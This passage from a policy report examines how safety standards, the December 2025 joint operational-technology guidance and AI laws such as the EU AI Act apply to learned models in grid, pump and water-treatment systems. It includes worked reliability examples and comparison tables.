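This rating is weaker than a ban, though people who want to keep AI out of safety equipment can cite it. A developer can use a technique rated "not recommended" if they record the reasons and agree them with the safety assessor. The row is also narrower than the summary suggests. Its full title is "Artificial intelligence – fault correction", which means software that repairs or works around a fault in a running system. It does not cover a neural network that decides whether to trip a breaker. The requirements for traceable, reviewable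 software are a bigger obstacle to such a network than this row.

Analog Devices also found a more encouraging clause in Part 7, under which AI can efficiently support supervisory actions in "diverse channels" of a system. These are separate components that do the same job by different methods, so one mistake is less likely to disable them all.

In early December 2026, the 2010 edition is still current. Voting on the third edition of Part 1 closed on 13 November, according to its catalogue entry (IEC, 2026), and The 61508 Association's *Standards Development* expected the new edition in early 2027. The new scope clarifies the position of AI, which it treats as a "software technology class", but the new Part 1 mostly refers readers to other documents for detailed requirements. A utility that cites the old row in its purchasing rules should check whether the new Part 3 keeps it.

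### A conventional monitor around a learned model

One of those other documents is ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), usually called TR 5469. It covers three arrangements:

- a learned model works inside a safety function
- a conventional safety function guards equipment that a learned model controls
- developers use AI to help design or check a safety function

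TR 5469 also sorts AI technology into three classes. Engineers can develop and check class I technology with existing safety standards. A decision tree small enough for a reviewer to read in full might qualify. Class II needs additional methods, and for class III, nobody has identified sufficient methods. As the certification company Nemko points out, TR 5469 is a technical report, so it offers guidance rather than requirements.

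ISO and IEC are developing a successor, the TS 22440 series. According to BSI, the British standards body, it keeps the three arrangements and adds specific details on machine learning. The series was still unfinished in spring 2026. Comments on the committee draft of Part 3, which contains worked examples, closed on 11 April, according to ISO/IEC.

The new edition of IEC 61508 may depend on the TS 22440 series. In a 2025 draft on BSI's website, the standard applies directly to class I models, but to class II models only in combination with the extra requirements in TS 22440. This could give some neural networks a recognised route into safety functions. However, if the new edition appears before the series is complete, developers of class II models will have to meet unpublished requirements.

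For most utilities, putting a conventional monitor around the learned model is more practical. In the pump example, a learned model could set the pump's speed while a separate trip, with its own pressure sensor, stops the pump at a fixed limit. Engineers can then test and certify the trip without proving anything about the model's weights.

The model still affects how reliable the trip has to be. Suppose the learned controller causes dangerous pressure once a year, while the old controller did so once in 10 years. A trip that fails 1 time in 200 would then allow a burst every 200 years instead of every 2,000. To restore the original level of safety, the utility needs a trip that fails at most 1 time in 2,000, which means SIL 3 instead of SIL 2. If the trip has to act more than once a year, engineers must use the targets for failures per hour, which look stricter. Counting how often the trip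 acts is therefore an easy way to notice that a new controller is worse than the old one.

A monitor works well for a pump because stopping the pump is usually safe, at least while the tank has water. Protection relays are harder to guard because both errors are dangerous. A relay that fails to trip leaves a fault on the line, and one that trips needlessly can overload neighbouring lines.

Suppose a conventional relay misses 1 fault in 1,000 and a machine-learning relay misses 1 in 100, with independent errors. If either relay can trip the breaker alone, the pair misses only 1 fault in 100,000, but every false trip by the machine-learning relay disconnects a healthy line. If both must agree, false trips become rare, but the pair misses about 1.1 per cent of faults, 11 times as many as the conventional relay alone. Adding the machine-learning relay makes sense only if the engineer knows whether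 a missed fault or a false trip is worse on that line and has measured how often the model makes the less serious error.

### The joint guidance of December 2025

Most of the models in the earlier cases are outside any safety function. The fullest advice on them is in *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), which CISA published jointly with ASD's ACSC and seven partner agencies. BP, five technology companies and some unnamed Australian infrastructure organisations contributed to it.

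The guidance defines AI in much the same words as New York's utility regulator but focuses on machine learning, language models and AI agents, so an owner can follow it without treating every unit commitment program as AI. The guidance groups its advice under four principles.

**Understand AI.** Owners should learn how AI can fail in operational technology and agree with the manufacturer, the supplier and any company that installs or manages the system on who is responsible for what. They should also train staff to check a model's output by other means, such as a separate temperature sensor or their own senses. The technician at Denver Water already listens for odd sounds on her rounds.

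Owners who decide they need AI in operational technology (OT) should set measurable goals before they buy it. In a fictional example, a company wants a model that predicts generator failures 30 days ahead. Its goals include 25 per cent less downtime, 15 per cent lower maintenance costs and few false alarms. Setting these goals first makes it harder to declare the project a success later on some other measure. Where possible, the OT network should send data out to the AI system, so that the AI system has no permanent connection into the network.

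This principle also covers suppliers. CISA and its partners advise owners to ask for:

- a contract that requires explicit details of AI features
- a software bill of materials, which lists a product's components, and information on where its models run
- notice if the supplier finds signs that the AI can give improper advice or take inappropriate action
- a clear policy on how the supplier may use operating data, including whether it may train models on them
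- the ability to run on the owner's premises without a constant internet connection
- conditions for switching AI features on and off, with the operator in control

This is a good basis for a contract, but it does not include notice of retraining, so a utility still needs its own clause on model changes. A bill of materials may not reveal retraining either, because its minimum contents under the guidance are the same for AI as for other software.

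The agencies advise owners to establish governance and assurance frameworks for AI. Senior managers should commit to overseeing AI, and engineers and security staff should help write the rules. Testing should begin on equipment built for tests, then move to realistic equipment that is not in service, and only then to live operations. The agencies acknowledge that international AI standards mostly suit office IT and that AI may fail to meet the safety standards for critical infrastructure. They refer owners to three documents from ETSI, the European telecommunications standards body, but these cover the security of models and their data, not the safety of pumps or relays.

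The guidance's section "Embed oversight and failsafe practices" begins, "Ultimately, humans are responsible for functional safety." An owner therefore cannot blame the model for an accident. Under the guidance, owners should limit active control by AI when no person is involved, and log the AI's decisions under a separate identity so that investigators can distinguish them from an operator's.

South Korea's agencies did not take part in the guidance, but if K-water followed it, the model in its dosing system could still adjust the dose every few minutes. K-water would need safety thresholds or a second sensor to bring in a person when, for example, the filtered water became too cloudy. Requiring approval for every adjustment might be worse, because an operator who had to approve several hundred doses a day would probably stop checking them.

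Owners should also compare a model's false alarm rate with how often the problem occurs. Suppose a utility has 200 pumps and one fails each month. A model that wrongly flags 2 per cent of the healthy pumps each month will produce about four false alarms for every real failure, even if it detects every failure.

To fail safely, the AI system has to stop working without disrupting critical operations. The agencies ask owners to add AI failures to their existing safety and incident plans. For a pump schedule, the plan could cover four cases:

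| Failure | How staff or software could detect it | Response |
|---|---|---|
| No new schedule arrives | A timer expires | Use a fixed schedule for the season |
| Yesterday's schedule arrives again | The date is wrong | Use the fixed schedule and call the supplier |
| The schedule breaks a limit, such as too many motor starts | A fixed rule rejects it | Use the fixed schedule |
| The schedule looks normal but expects too little demand | The tank falls faster than planned | Start another pump and take over by hand |

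Software can catch the first three automatically. Catching the last requires a comparison with the real tank, and someone must decide in advance how large a difference should trigger a response.

Operators would often return to a non-AI demand forecast too late if the agencies' threshold for doing so depended on recent errors. During Winter Storm Elliott, operators could not confirm how wrong their forecasts were until the cold arrived. A threshold based on the inputs, such as a predicted temperature below any in the training data, could have warned them days ahead.

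All of this advice is voluntary. According to its disclaimer, the document does not "impose requirements", and it leaves existing legal duties unchanged. A utility can make parts of the advice binding on a supplier by copying them into a contract.

### Security and management standards

IEC 61508 has few requirements about attackers and refers readers to IEC 62443, a series of standards on the security of industrial control systems. Under IEC 62443, an owner groups systems with similar security needs into zones and controls every connection between zones. The owner then chooses a security level for each zone, from 1, which protects against accidental or casual misuse, to 4, which protects against skilled attackers with extensive resources. Higher levels have stricter requirements in areas such as passwords, data flows and recovery. Other parts of the series require suppliers to develop products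 securely and handle security flaws.

A water company could put its pump controllers in one zone and an AI scheduling server in another, then allow the server to send only schedules, not direct motor commands. This limits what an attacker who took over the server could do. It also reduces some of the harm from unintentional errors, although a bad schedule could still pass through the permitted connection.

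Suppliers can have products certified to parts of the series. In August 2026 the certification programme ISASecure introduced a scheme for highly critical components, according to Automation World's *ISASecure Launches HCSA Certification Scheme For High-Criticality Industrial Components* (2026). Such a certificate is evidence that a controller resists attack, but not that a model inside it makes good decisions.

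ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, applies to organisations that develop or use AI, including utilities and their suppliers. An organisation must set an AI policy, assign responsibilities, assess risks and effects on people, and choose controls to deal with them. It must also carry out internal audits and correct any problems it finds. An outside auditor can certify that it meets the standard.

Certification would make an organisation less likely to depend on unvetted models, since it can hardly assess the risks of models it has not listed. But the organisation chooses the scope of its certificate. A supplier could certify its chatbot team and leave out the team that makes demand forecasts, so a buyer should check the scope. The standard also sets no maximum forecast error. A supplier whose forecast was 8 per cent too low on the coldest day of the year might keep its certificate if it investigated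 the error properly.

NIST is planning guidance closer to utilities' needs. Its AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide from 2023, helps organisations in any industry identify, measure and manage the risks of AI. *Concept Note* (Sheh and Stanley, 2026), a two-page document dated 7 April, announced that NIST would write a version of the framework, called a profile, for critical infrastructure. The profile would help operators choose ways to manage risk and explain their requirements to suppliers.

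The plans include several ideas that would have helped in the earlier cases, such as a plant-monitoring system that checks whether conditions have moved outside the range in which the model was verified, and optimisation software that loses performance gradually in bad conditions and alerts its human supervisors. Sheh and Stanley also wanted the profile to address deterministic behaviour, fail-safe operation and the problems of old equipment. The note includes a request for examples and comments, but it does not specify how many storms a utility should include in a test or when it should switch a model off.

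The profile appears to be at an early stage. NIST's AI overview page, *Super intelligence* (2017), still listed the concept note when NIST updated the page on 30 September 2026, and no draft seems to have followed by early December. NIST is also revising its general guide to OT security, *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2026), and invited comments on it until 30 November. The announcement mentions new material on water systems and cloud computing but not AI.

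### Which standards apply to which tools

A protective function can fall outside the usual SIL system, as line relays do. Utilities generally buy these relays to standards written for them, such as the IEC 60255 series, which covers their accuracy, speed and resistance to electrical disturbances. On the North American bulk grid, NERC's PRC-005 requires maintenance. For a digital relay, the utility must periodically verify the settings, the essential inputs and outputs, and the measurements of current and voltage. A relay that uses a learned model could pass these checks and still respond badly to an unusual fault.

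The table assumes that each tool contains a learned model and that the relay protects a bulk transmission line in North America. The switching recommender and the demand forecast serve the same grid, and the pump schedule is for a water utility. The table omits AI statutes. Its two binding standards contain no provisions specific to AI, and neither normally applies to a day-ahead forecast.

| Standard or guidance | Protection relay | Switching recommender | Day-ahead demand forecast | Pump schedule | Binding? |
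|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IEC 61508 and its industry versions | Possible, but utilities usually use relay standards | Not normally | No | No, but they can apply to the pump's safety trip | Only if a law or contract requires it |
| TR 5469, and later TS 22440 | Yes, if the relay counts as a safety function | Not normally | No | Yes, for a conventional trip that guards the pump | No |
| Joint guidance of December 2025 | Yes | Yes | Yes, where control-room systems rely on it | Yes | No |
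| IEC 62443 | Yes | Yes | Mainly its connection to the control system | Yes | Only if a law or contract requires it |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | Yes, through the organisation that makes or uses it | Yes, in the same way | Yes, in the same way | Yes, in the same way | Only if a law or contract requires it |
| NIST's planned profile | Probably | Probably | Probably | Probably | No, and NIST has not finished it |
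| NERC's PRC-005 | Yes, for maintenance | No | No | No | Yes |
| NERC's CIP standards | Yes, for security | Possibly, if operators depend on it within 15 minutes | Not normally | No | Yes |

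## AI laws that reach energy and water utilities

Engineering standards usually bind a utility only if a law or contract requires them. From December 2027, the strictest duties in the European Union's AI Act will apply to some of the AI in energy and water supply. Montana has a much shorter law covering AI that controls infrastructure. California's legislature considered two bills and enacted neither. Ofgem, the energy regulator for Great Britain, has published voluntary guidance. An order in New York is mainly a request that utilities report the AI they use.

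### The high-risk category in the EU AI Act

The AI Act entered into force in August 2024. It bans a few uses of AI, sets detailed requirements for high-risk systems, and leaves most others with few or no duties. The high-risk requirements include risk management, technical documentation and record keeping, according to the Florence School of Regulation's *The AI Act in the electricity sector*. Most of these requirements fall on the provider, the company that develops the system or sells it under its own name. The utility that uses the system is the deployer and has lighter duties.

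The data used to train and test a high-risk system must also meet quality criteria. If a demand model were classed as high-risk, its supplier would find it hard to defend training it on three mild winters.

Most utility systems that qualify do so through Annex III, the Act's list of sensitive uses. The list includes AI "intended to be used as safety components" in running critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity, but it does not mention wastewater.

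The duties for Annex III systems were due to start on 2 August 2026. In July, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act to move the date to 2 December 2027, because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. For AI in products that other EU safety laws cover, such as lifts, the date is now 2 August 2028.

Since February 2025, providers and deployers of AI in the EU, including every utility that uses it, have had to work on their staff's "AI literacy", whatever the system's level of risk. The July amendments softened this duty, so an employer must now take measures to support literacy but need not guarantee that anyone reaches a particular level. The duty still gives a utility a legal reason to teach its planners which forecasts come from a learned model.

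### What counts as a safety component

Under the amended Act, a component of a product or AI system is a safety component if it meets either of two conditions:

- It fulfils a safety function, which means that its intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to the health and safety of people or to property.
- Its failure or malfunction endangers the health and safety of people or property.

The amendments also added two rules for borderline cases. An AI system is not a safety component if it is used solely for non-safety aspects of tasks such as performance optimisation or automation, but a system whose failure would endanger health and safety always counts as a safety component.

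The intended purpose is whatever the provider describes in its instructions, sales materials and technical documents, so the provider has a lot of influence over the classification. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) limit that influence. Excluding high-risk uses in the terms of service is not enough to avoid the high-risk classification if the provider's examples or advertising promote those uses. A general-purpose assistant sold as suitable for almost any task may count as high-risk unless its provider consistently rules out high-risk uses.

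Recital 55, in the Act's introduction, describes safety components more narrowly for infrastructure, as systems that "directly protect the physical integrity" of the infrastructure, or protect people and property, but are not necessary for it to function (ai-act-law.eu, *Recital 55 Classification of high-risk AI systems in critical infrastructure*). An emergency stop button fits this description because the plant can run without it.

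A learned controller that sets chemical doses, like K-water's, is hard to classify. The recital seems to exclude it because it is part of how the plant works, but it meets the second condition in the definition because a wrong dose could make people ill. A recital can help a court interpret an article but can't override it, so such a controller in Europe would probably be a safety component. A supplier could still argue that it isn't one, and on that reading the Act would cover an alarm beside the dosing pump more clearly than the model that controls the pump.

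The Commission's draft guidelines follow the recital closely. According to *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight*, a summary by the law firm McCann FitzGerald, a system counts as high-risk only if it directly protects the infrastructure, for example by detecting a dangerous situation or limiting the harm from one. Tools that only inform people or improve efficiency are excluded. The draft adds that a national government must have designated the utility using the system as a "critical entity" under a separate EU directive. The same product could therefore be high-risk when a large city's water company uses it but carry none of the duties when a village does.

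The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means. The Commission published them in draft in May 2026, two months before the definition changed. The Florence School expected a final version by the end of 2026.

### A pressure monitor, a demand forecaster and a switching recommender

The European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure*, a web page that accompanies the draft, lists examples on both sides of the line.

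| AI system | High-risk in the draft? | Commission's reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Pressure sensor in a water-pressure monitoring system | Yes | It is a safety component in the supply of drinking water |
| Prediction of sewer overflows that affect drinking water | Yes | The same |
| Detection of unusual grid data to support decisions on load distribution, stability or shutdown | Yes | It supports decisions about critical functions |
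| Detection of unusual grid data for an operator to check | No | It only adds to the operator's information |
| Warnings of likely power outages | No | It is one precaution among several |
| Energy demand forecasts | No | Other systems handle the core safety functions |
| Forecasts of grid imbalances, for example every 15 minutes | No | No direct link to harm |

A learned model that monitors water pressure and warns staff of dangerous changes is the clearest of the three cases. It is high-risk when a designated utility uses it. Software that lowers pressure to save electricity is harder to classify, because its purpose is optimisation but too low a pressure can contaminate the water. The Commission's reasoning on demand forecasts suggests that a separate low-pressure safeguard would help keep such software out of the high-risk category. Utilities would then have a legal reason, as well as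 an engineering one, to pair a learned model with a conventional monitor.

The draft excludes demand forecasters from the category, even those that make short-term imbalance forecasts, although the Commission accepts that a malfunction there could affect grid stability and the electricity supply. One argument against the exclusion is that neither the definition nor the new rule on dangerous failures contains the word "directly". During Winter Storm Elliott, forecasts that were too low left operators with fewer plants available in freezing weather. But several human decisions and many equipment failures came between those forecasts and the power cuts, and the July amendments were meant to make the category more precise, not wider. A court would probably agree with the Commission, but the text is not clear enough to be certain.

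A switching recommender is the hardest case to classify, because none of the examples matches it. TenneT's GridOptions mainly relieves congestion without expensive redispatch, which looks like optimisation. If a supplier sold similar software to prevent dangerous overloads after a line fails, its intended purpose would be much closer to a safety function. The two examples of anomaly detection don't help much, because both inform an operator but the draft puts them in different classes.

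The law firm Cuatrecasas reports the Commission's view that a system can be high-risk even when people are involved in its decisions. Yet one of the Commission's reasons for excluding outage-warning tools is that they do not act by themselves. The Commission adds that a false warning would not cause an outage, but it does not discuss missed warnings, which are more dangerous. The case for classifying a switching recommender as high-risk is stronger, because a bad recommendation can overload a line if the operator follows it.

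It is also unclear whether GridOptions counts as AI under the Act. The Act covers systems that infer from their input how to generate an output, and the Commission notes that not every automated decision-making system does this. GridOptions relies on conventional optimisation, but that may not exclude it, because the amended Act's list of AI types, which certifiers will use, includes systems "based on search and optimisation".

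### Exemptions for narrow and preparatory tasks

An Annex III system can be exempt from the high-risk category under Article 6(3) if it poses no significant risk of harm and does only limited work, such as a narrow procedural task like sorting documents, or preparation for an assessment that a person then makes. If CAISO's assistant operated in Europe, its agent that finds earlier outage requests with similar equipment might qualify for this exemption, though it would need it only if it were considered a safety component.

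The law firm McCann FitzGerald expects the exemption for narrow or preparatory tasks to matter little for infrastructure. Directly protecting a grid or water network goes beyond such tasks, and a system that doesn't directly protect one is usually outside the high-risk category anyway. A switching recommender that counted as a safety component would have trouble qualifying for the exemption, because choosing a specific action is the main part of the decision.

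A provider that relies on the exemption must document its reasoning before it sells the system and register the system in an EU database, though the July amendments reduced the information required. A provider that decides its product is not a safety component, and so falls outside the category, has neither duty. The database will therefore contain almost no information about demand forecasters, even if utilities across Europe depend on them.

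### Systems already in use

Article 111 could matter more to utilities than the definition. The Act's duties apply to a high-risk system already on the market or in service before 2 December 2027 only if its design changes significantly after that date. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design does not change. That deadline would probably apply to a city's own water department, but it is less clear whether it would apply to a company the city owns.

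The European Union explained in the amendments that the rule covers every unit of a type and model, not just those already sold. For example, a supplier that sells one pressure monitor that uses machine learning in November 2027 can sell the same model to another utility in 2035 without meeting the high-risk requirements, provided the design has not changed. A competitor that launches a better monitor in 2028 must meet all of those requirements.

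This gives suppliers time to prepare, and it spares utilities from removing equipment that works. But it also rewards suppliers for leaving an old design alone or describing each change as minor. An invented example shows how such changes could add up:

| Year | Change to a pressure-monitoring product | Is it a significant design change? |
|---|---|---|
| 2027 | It warns staff of unusual pressure | The original design |
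| 2028 to 2032 | The supplier retrains the model every month | Unclear |
| 2029 | It also proposes valve settings for approval | Probably |
| 2031 | It changes valve settings by itself at night | Almost certainly |

Retraining makes Article 111 difficult to apply, because the article does not specify whether to compare each version of a model with the one before it or with the version in service on 2 December 2027. After 60 monthly updates, a model may have none of its original weights, even though each update changed little.

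Another recital in the original Act equates a significant change with a "substantial modification". The Act defines that term partly as a change the provider did not plan for in its first conformity assessment. A system sold before the deadline never needed that assessment, so there may be no plan to compare the change against. A utility that reruns a fixed set of test days to detect unannounced updates can at least keep the results from late 2027 as evidence.

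Under Article 25, a utility can also take on the provider's duties, even if it developed nothing, by changing the intended purpose of an AI system so that the system becomes high-risk. For example, an engineer might connect a pressure forecast sold for planning to an automatic shutdown. The original supplier must then help with documents and technical access, unless it clearly specified that customers were not to turn its product into a high-risk system. Many suppliers will have good reason to include that restriction, and a utility that overlooks it could take on the provider's duties without the information it needs to meet them.

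### Montana, California and Great Britain

Montana's law mostly limits regulation. The Montana Legislature's *SB 212* (2025) created a "right to compute", under which the government may restrict private computing only for a compelling reason. Its one duty for infrastructure, in the Montana Legislature's *Infrastructure controlled by critical artificial intelligence system* (2025), applies when a critical AI system controls a facility "in whole or in part". The deployer must then write a reasonable risk management policy that considers recognised guidance, such as NIST's AI Risk Management Framework.

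The deployer writes this policy after putting the system into service, so the law does not require anyone to test the system first. The Montana Legislature's *Definitions* limits the law to machine learning. The law could cover a learned dosing controller, but probably not a day-ahead demand forecast, because the forecast informs people and controls nothing.

MultiState's *Montana is the First State to Guarantee Computational Freedom* reports that an earlier version of the bill required deployers to be able to disable the AI's control and "revert to human control within a reasonable amount of time". Legislators removed that requirement, the only one that would have made a utility keep a fallback, before the bill passed.

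California Senator Jerry McNerney introduced SB 833 in February 2025. The bill would have applied to state agencies that use AI to operate, manage, oversee or control access to critical infrastructure, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 833* (2025). Each agency would have had to set up human oversight of the system. The bill would not have covered PG&E's wildfire models, because PG&E is a private company.

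The Senate passed SB 833 by 37 votes to 0, but the bill stalled in the Assembly. CalMatters' bill tracker entry, *SB 833* (2025), records that a committee held it again on 13 August 2026. The bill lapsed when the two-year session ended.

McNerney's second attempt, SB 1011, was aimed at the utilities themselves. As introduced, it would have limited their use of automated decision systems and required that qualified staff be able to override them, according to the California Senate Committee on Energy, Utilities and Communications' *SB 1011* (2026). The California Legislature's *SB 1011* describes a later version that would instead have told the state's utility regulator, the CPUC, to set standards for AI at electricity and gas companies, including human review in certain operations. Those standards could have applied to PG&E's shut-off models. LegiScan's *CA SB1011* (2026) shows that the bill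 went to the inactive file on 28 May at McNerney's request, and it never passed the Senate.

Ofgem regulates electricity and gas in Great Britain, but not water. In May it updated *Ethical AI use in the energy sector* (2026), adding a practice on how well an organisation can explain its use of AI. The guidance covers governance, risk and staff competence. It applies to AI in general, so a company can follow it for a demand forecast as well as a controller. Ofgem describes the guidance as good practice and encourages the sector to adopt it. Companies are still bound by their licences and existing law.

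| Measure | Who is bound | What triggers it | What they must do | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk duties | Providers, and to a lesser extent deployers | AI intended as a safety component in energy or water supply | Manage risks, check data, document and keep records | Law; duties start on 2 December 2027 |
| Montana's Right to Compute Act | Deployers | Critical AI that controls infrastructure, even partly | Write a risk management policy after deployment | In force |
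| California's SB 833 | State agencies | AI that runs critical infrastructure or controls access to it | Set up human oversight | Failed |
| California's SB 1011, later version | The CPUC, and through it electricity and gas companies | Use of AI models by those companies | Follow the CPUC's standards, with human review of some uses | Failed |
| Ofgem's guidance | Nobody | Any use of AI in the energy sector | Voluntary good practice | Published |

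### Whether utilities need AI-specific duties

Supporters of special rules argue that the stakes are unusually high. The California Senate Privacy, Digital Technologies, and Consumer Protection Committee's *SB 1011* (2026) cites the importance of energy infrastructure for public safety and wildfire prevention as utilities deploy more AI. Labour organisations, including three locals of the Utility Workers Union of America, sponsored the bill. Their members know the equipment but also have jobs to protect, and the bill's title included "Workforce Protection". In Europe, the Florence School notes frequent criticism that the definition of a safety component is too narrow and leaves out promising uses such as managing customers' demand.

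The opposing view is that utilities are already accountable for the results of their decisions. A grid company has to meet reliability rules whether its forecast came from a neural network or a spreadsheet. In its call for input, Ofgem (2024) took the initial view that existing regulation was "adequate to capture use of AI" and that guidance would be a useful addition.

Energy UK (2025), an industry association, found even Ofgem's draft guidance too prescriptive. It objected to an expectation that organisations appoint an AI officer, and asked Ofgem to replace phrases such as "should be" with "could be". Eurelectric, which represents Europe's electricity industry, wants the EU to exclude supportive software from its high-risk category, arguing that including it would mean more compliance work "without added safety".

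Existing law has the advantage of covering a failure whatever caused it, so nobody has to decide whether a tool is AI. Its weakness is that a reliability rule may penalise a utility after a blackout without having required anyone to test its forecasts on past storms. Security rules require checks in advance, but not of a forecast's accuracy.

Liability law fills only part of the gap. According to the Florence School, EU rules on defective products now cover software, but claims for damage to the electricity network itself depend on each country's law. A grid company harmed by a bad update might have to rely on its contract with the supplier.

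The argument about delay is also stronger against some rules than others. Holding up a tool like NESO's solar forecast for six months could cost as much as £15 million, by NESO's upper estimate of its value. The EU's high-risk duties are unlikely to cause such a delay, because the draft guidelines leave forecasting out. Delay is a stronger objection to a rule that a person must approve every action, since K-water's dosing models, for example, would then lose much of their speed advantage.

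Lawmakers could answer both objections by imposing a lighter duty on a wider range of tools. For a demand forecast, they could require the utility to test each major version on data from past storms and keep a fallback that staff have practised. This would cost much less than meeting the full high-risk requirements, and it would cover the forecasts that the EU and Montana laws leave out.
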